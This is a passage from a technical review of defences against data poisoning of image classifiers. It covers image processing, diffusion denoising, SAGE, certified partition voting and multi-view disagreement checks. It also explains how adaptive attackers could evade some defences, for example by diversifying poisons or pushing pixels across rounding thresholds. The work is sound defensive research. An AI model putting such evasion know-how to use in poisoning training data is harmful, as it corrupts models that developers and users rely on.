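The blur result is weak evidence about whether blurring works as a defence. The filter had a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably in pixels, which gives a neighbouring pixel a weight of about $e^{-50}$ relative to the central one. This leaves the image practically unchanged, so a wider blur might still work.

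Other tests of image processing used single targets. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) redraws every training image with a neural network before training the classifier. The network divides a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 by 8 grid and represents each cell by one of 512 learned patterns. Without a defence, 44% of gradient matching attacks succeeded. Redrawing the images stopped all of them but reduced accuracy from 94.84% to 92.80%. JPEG compression also stopped every attack, but accuracy was lower, at 90.00%.

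The low success rates are plausible because the grid encodes a 24,576-bit image in only 576 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden perturbation. But Branch and colleagues report that the redrawn images differ from the originals by about 1% of the pixel range or less. A 576-bit code could hardly be that accurate, which makes their account of how the defence works less convincing.

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add random noise to the training images and remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into natural pictures. The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model restores the image without it. When the attacker knew the frozen extractor, the lowest noise level cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to between 0 and 4% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. In the setting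 where 4% of attacks still succeeded, the highest noise level cut this to 1% but lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 79.2%. Success rates fell to between 0 and 16% across seven attacks, covering both transfer learning and training from scratch.

### Changing how the network trains

Differentially private training limits how much any one image can change the network's parameters and adds random noise to each step. It could weaken gradient matching in particular, because Chen and colleagues' attack makes the poisons' gradients larger to increase their effect. When Chen and colleagues tried this defence against multi-target poisons, it greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

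EPIc, another defence tested, groups training images by their gradients and drops those isolated from the rest. It relies on poisoned images having unusual gradients. EPIc reduced the threat, but about 20% of the target object's images were still affected.

Single-target tests in *SAGE* cast doubt on how well EPIc finds such poisons. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, EPIc discarded around 20,000 of the 50,000 training images but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Discarding as many images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. Even so, the attack succeeded in only 5 to 10% of trials, so finding the poisons cannot be the main reason its success rate fell.

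### Using a few known poisons

SAGE needs a small set of training images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the set has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. The defence relies on poisoned images resembling one another in feature space.

To measure resemblance, the team trained a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, which shares no images with CIFAR-10. For each remaining training image $i$, the defence computes a weighted share of poisons among the verified images $G$,

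$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. The defence removes an image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With two poisons and 20 clean images, the average weight of the poisons must then be at least ten times that of the clean images.

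In CIFAR-10 tests against the feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisons in every setting. It removed less than 2% of the training set, and between 35 and 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded in at most one in 20 trials (5%), but even no successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

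The results for gradient matching are harder to interpret. At a perturbation bound of 8, Deep k-NN removed only 205 of 50,000 images and 19 of 500 poisons. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%, and accuracy fell from 94.87% to 89.73%. Removing 0.4% of the images should not lower accuracy by five points. The defended and undefended networks may therefore have differed in some other aspect of training, which could also explain some of SAGE's effect. This problem does not affect the counts of poisons found, and SAGE found far more of them.

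On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons and lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%, with no loss of accuracy. Its main drawback is that it needs two verified poisons. The team cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisons and an inspector recognises one in seven of them, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average.

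All of SAGE's triggerless tests used one target photograph per attack. Poisons made from averaged views still share one objective and may resemble one another as much as single-target poisons do. An attacker could make the poisons more varied by assigning groups of them to different views, and two verified examples might then represent only some of the groups.

### Guarantees for a photograph or a group of views

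A certified defence proves that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. Hong and colleagues obtain such a proof by repeating the noising, denoising and training many times, typically more than 1,000, and letting the resulting models vote. If at least a share $p$ of the models agree on a photograph's label, the guarantee covers changes to the training set of total length up to

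$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p=0.999$ and $\sigma=1$, this is about 3.1.

Typical attacks are much larger than the guarantee covers. If an attacker changes every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255, the change has a length of 1.7 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Five such poisons together reach 3.9, and 500 reach 39. The guarantee therefore does not cover the low success rates, which are experimental results. In practice, the defence also worked with a single trained model, which avoids most of the computation but loses the guarantee.

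Another type of guarantee holds up to a certain number of poisons. In deep partition aggregation, the defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. One poison can affect only the model trained on its part, so $K$ poisons can change at most $K$ votes. A label is safe if it leads by more than $2K$ votes.

A vote among 20 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, would withstand five poisons in a set of 500 if at least 16 models chose the correct label. But each model would learn from only 25 images, or two or three per class. The main experiment of Chen and colleagues used 500 poisons, so the correct label would have to lead by more than 1,000 votes. That would require more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 50 images, which is hardly practical for training from scratch.

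Defending an object requires a guarantee that covers many photographs at once. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives one for groups of test inputs under deep partition aggregation. When each input is certified separately, the calculation allows the attacker to corrupt the worst $K$ models for that input, but a real attacker has only one set of poisons for all of them. The group guarantee is the minimum share of inputs that keep their correct labels, whichever $K$ models the attacker corrupts. The paper is about text, but a defender could apply the theorem to 100 photographs of a car. The guarantee would cover those 100 photographs, but its coverage of the views between them would be only statistical.

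A defender who knows more about the models might need fewer parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds cases in which ten parts with this knowledge give stronger guarantees than 1,000 without it. However, these guarantees cover changed labels, not the changed pixels of a clean-label attack.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops existing poisons may fail against an attacker who expects it. *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that once a detector relies on some feature of poisons, an attacker can suppress that feature by adding a term to the optimisation. Earlier adaptive attacks have made poisoned images less distinct from clean ones while keeping the poison effective.

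*SAGE* describes two ways to attack its defence but tests neither. An attacker could make the poisons less similar to the verified ones or less similar to each other. An attacker who lacks the extractor's weights and the list of verified images would struggle to do the first. Making the poisons more varied requires neither, though each one might be less effective.

Image processing has a comparable weakness. The multi-target poisons that failed after bit-depth reduction were made by an attacker who had not planned for it. If evenly spread pixel values are rounded to four evenly spaced levels, more than a third of them lie within 16 of a rounding threshold. An attacker could push selected values across a threshold, and the defence would then enlarge those changes from 16 to 85. An attacker can also include compression when making the poisons, just as gradient matching includes random crops.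 The near-zero success rates in the table are therefore strong evidence of protection only when the attacker does not know about the processing.

### Protecting the most vulnerable inputs first

A defender can concentrate on the inputs that an attacker could most easily get misclassified, instead of treating the whole training set. Xu and colleagues propose ranking test inputs by how consistently unpoisoned models classify them during training. The defender would then inspect the least consistent ones manually, apply a certified defence to them, or check whether several models disagree on them. The ranking relies on a property of the target and not of the poisons, so it does not depend on which attack is used.

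The team did not test whether protecting the inputs at the top of the list prevents attacks. The ranking needs many training runs, whereas computing the poisoning distance takes 1.3 seconds per image for all nine wrong labels once the defender has a trained model. A good score does not make an input safe, since attacks often succeeded even on the hardest CIFAR-10 targets.

The ranking also assumes that the defender can train a clean model. If the available data already contain poisons, a successful attack could make the model predict the same wrong label for the target very consistently. A score based only on the most frequent prediction would then rate the target as safe, although it would score badly if the true label were used.

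A defender could photograph valuable or safety-critical objects from many sides and rank the views by how consistently clean models recognise them. If clean models recognise a stop sign less consistently from one side, that view might need extra checks. This approach is untested, and it would work only for objects the defender can identify in advance.

### Comparing predictions over several views

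Poisons made from one view of a car often fail when the car turns. A system that sees the same object several times could therefore detect some attacks by comparing its predictions and flagging disagreement. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bullseye Polytope tested such a check.

Suppose the system takes five photographs from well-separated angles, each has the same chance $S$ of getting the poison class, and the others get the correct label. If the outcomes are independent, all five are wrong with probability $S^5$, and the predictions disagree with probability

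$$1-S^5-(1-S)^5 .$$

| Success rate $S$ | Predictions disagree | All five wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 33% | 86% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 50% | 94% | 3% | 50% |
| 90% | 41% | 59% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Labels for different views of the object disagree most often when the attack works on about half of the views, as Bullseye Polytope did with five known views and frozen extractors. If an attack works on 90% of views, close to the best rate of Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, more than half of the sets of five views would get five identical wrong labels and pass the check. A poison that works on every view would always pass. A majority vote without a disagreement alarm helps against weak attacks, but makes an attack that works on most views even more reliable.

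Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the check works best when the camera or the object moves far between photographs. It fails against an attacker who can keep one vulnerable side facing the camera.

Ordinary errors also set off the alarm. If a clean model labels each view correctly 95% of the time, at least one of five independent predictions is wrong in about 23% of cases. A developer could lower the false-alarm rate by requiring two or more wrong labels of the same class, but would then miss some attacks. The system must also confirm that all the photographs show the same object, which is easier for a car tracked through a video than for unrelated pictures uploaded to a website.

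When poisons cover all views, a model may label every view of the car consistently, so the defender needs a comparison that does not depend on the angle. Models trained on separate parts of the data can disagree about the same photograph. Different network designs trained on the same data may also disagree, but poisons made with a VGG11 surrogate succeeded on most views against three other designs. Separating the data is therefore the stronger check, provided that the attacker has not poisoned most of the parts.
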